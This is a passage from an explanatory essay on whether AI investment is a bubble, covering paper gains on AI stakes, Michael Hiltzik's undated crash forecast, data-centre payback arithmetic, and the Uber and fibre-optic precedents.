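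Rising valuations have also made other companies' profits look higher. Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia own stakes in AI companies and report increases in the value of those stakes as income. DSHR's Blog (2026) cites a calculation that such paper gains raised the earnings of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, by about 12 percent in one quarter. If OpenAI had to raise money at a lower valuation, these companies would have to report losses, which could worsen a fall in the market.

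All this makes a crash possible without showing when it might come. Hiltzik's headline told readers to prepare for one but gave no date. Brooks, whom Hiltzik admires, was more careful in 2018, when he attached dates to his forecasts and promised to grade them every year for 32 years. A reader who sold Nvidia shares because of Hiltzik's column would have had little to regret at first, since Marcus found that they fell 2 percent in the six months after GPT-5's release. But that was a pause rather than a crash, and because Hiltzik set no deadline, his forecast could look premature for years without being proved wrong.

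### Why good technology can be a bad investment

In his August 2025 column, Hiltzik joined the two claims by treating GPT-5's failure as a reason to expect investors to lose their money. But investors can lose money on a technology that works, because their return depends on how much they paid and how much of the benefit they can keep.

Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre whose chips last five years. It has to make $2 billion a year after running costs to get its money back. If rivals with equally good models force it to cut its prices, and it makes only $1 billion a year, it loses half its investment, while its customers get the same AI for less. Faster progress can make the loss bigger, because customers may switch to a new model before an older one has earned back its cost.

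Popularity doesn't settle the matter either. Doctorow (2023), in *What Kind of Bubble is AI?*, compared AI to Uber, where investors' subsidies kept users happy for as long as the money lasted. Uber lost $33 billion over its first fourteen years, and American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (2026) argues that Uber's backers were aiming for a huge payout from its public share sale. Early investors who sell at that point can do well even if the buyers never get their money back.

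Fibre-optic cable is the closest precedent. According to Bloomberg's *‘I Believe It’s a Bubble’* (2025), the technology writer George Gilder declared in late 2000 that the cable was transforming culture, economics and politics more thoroughly than the computer had. Many investors in the cables lost their money in the dot-com crash, but the cables carried the internet traffic of the following decades. Hiltzik told a similar story about Xerox in *Dealers of Lightning*.
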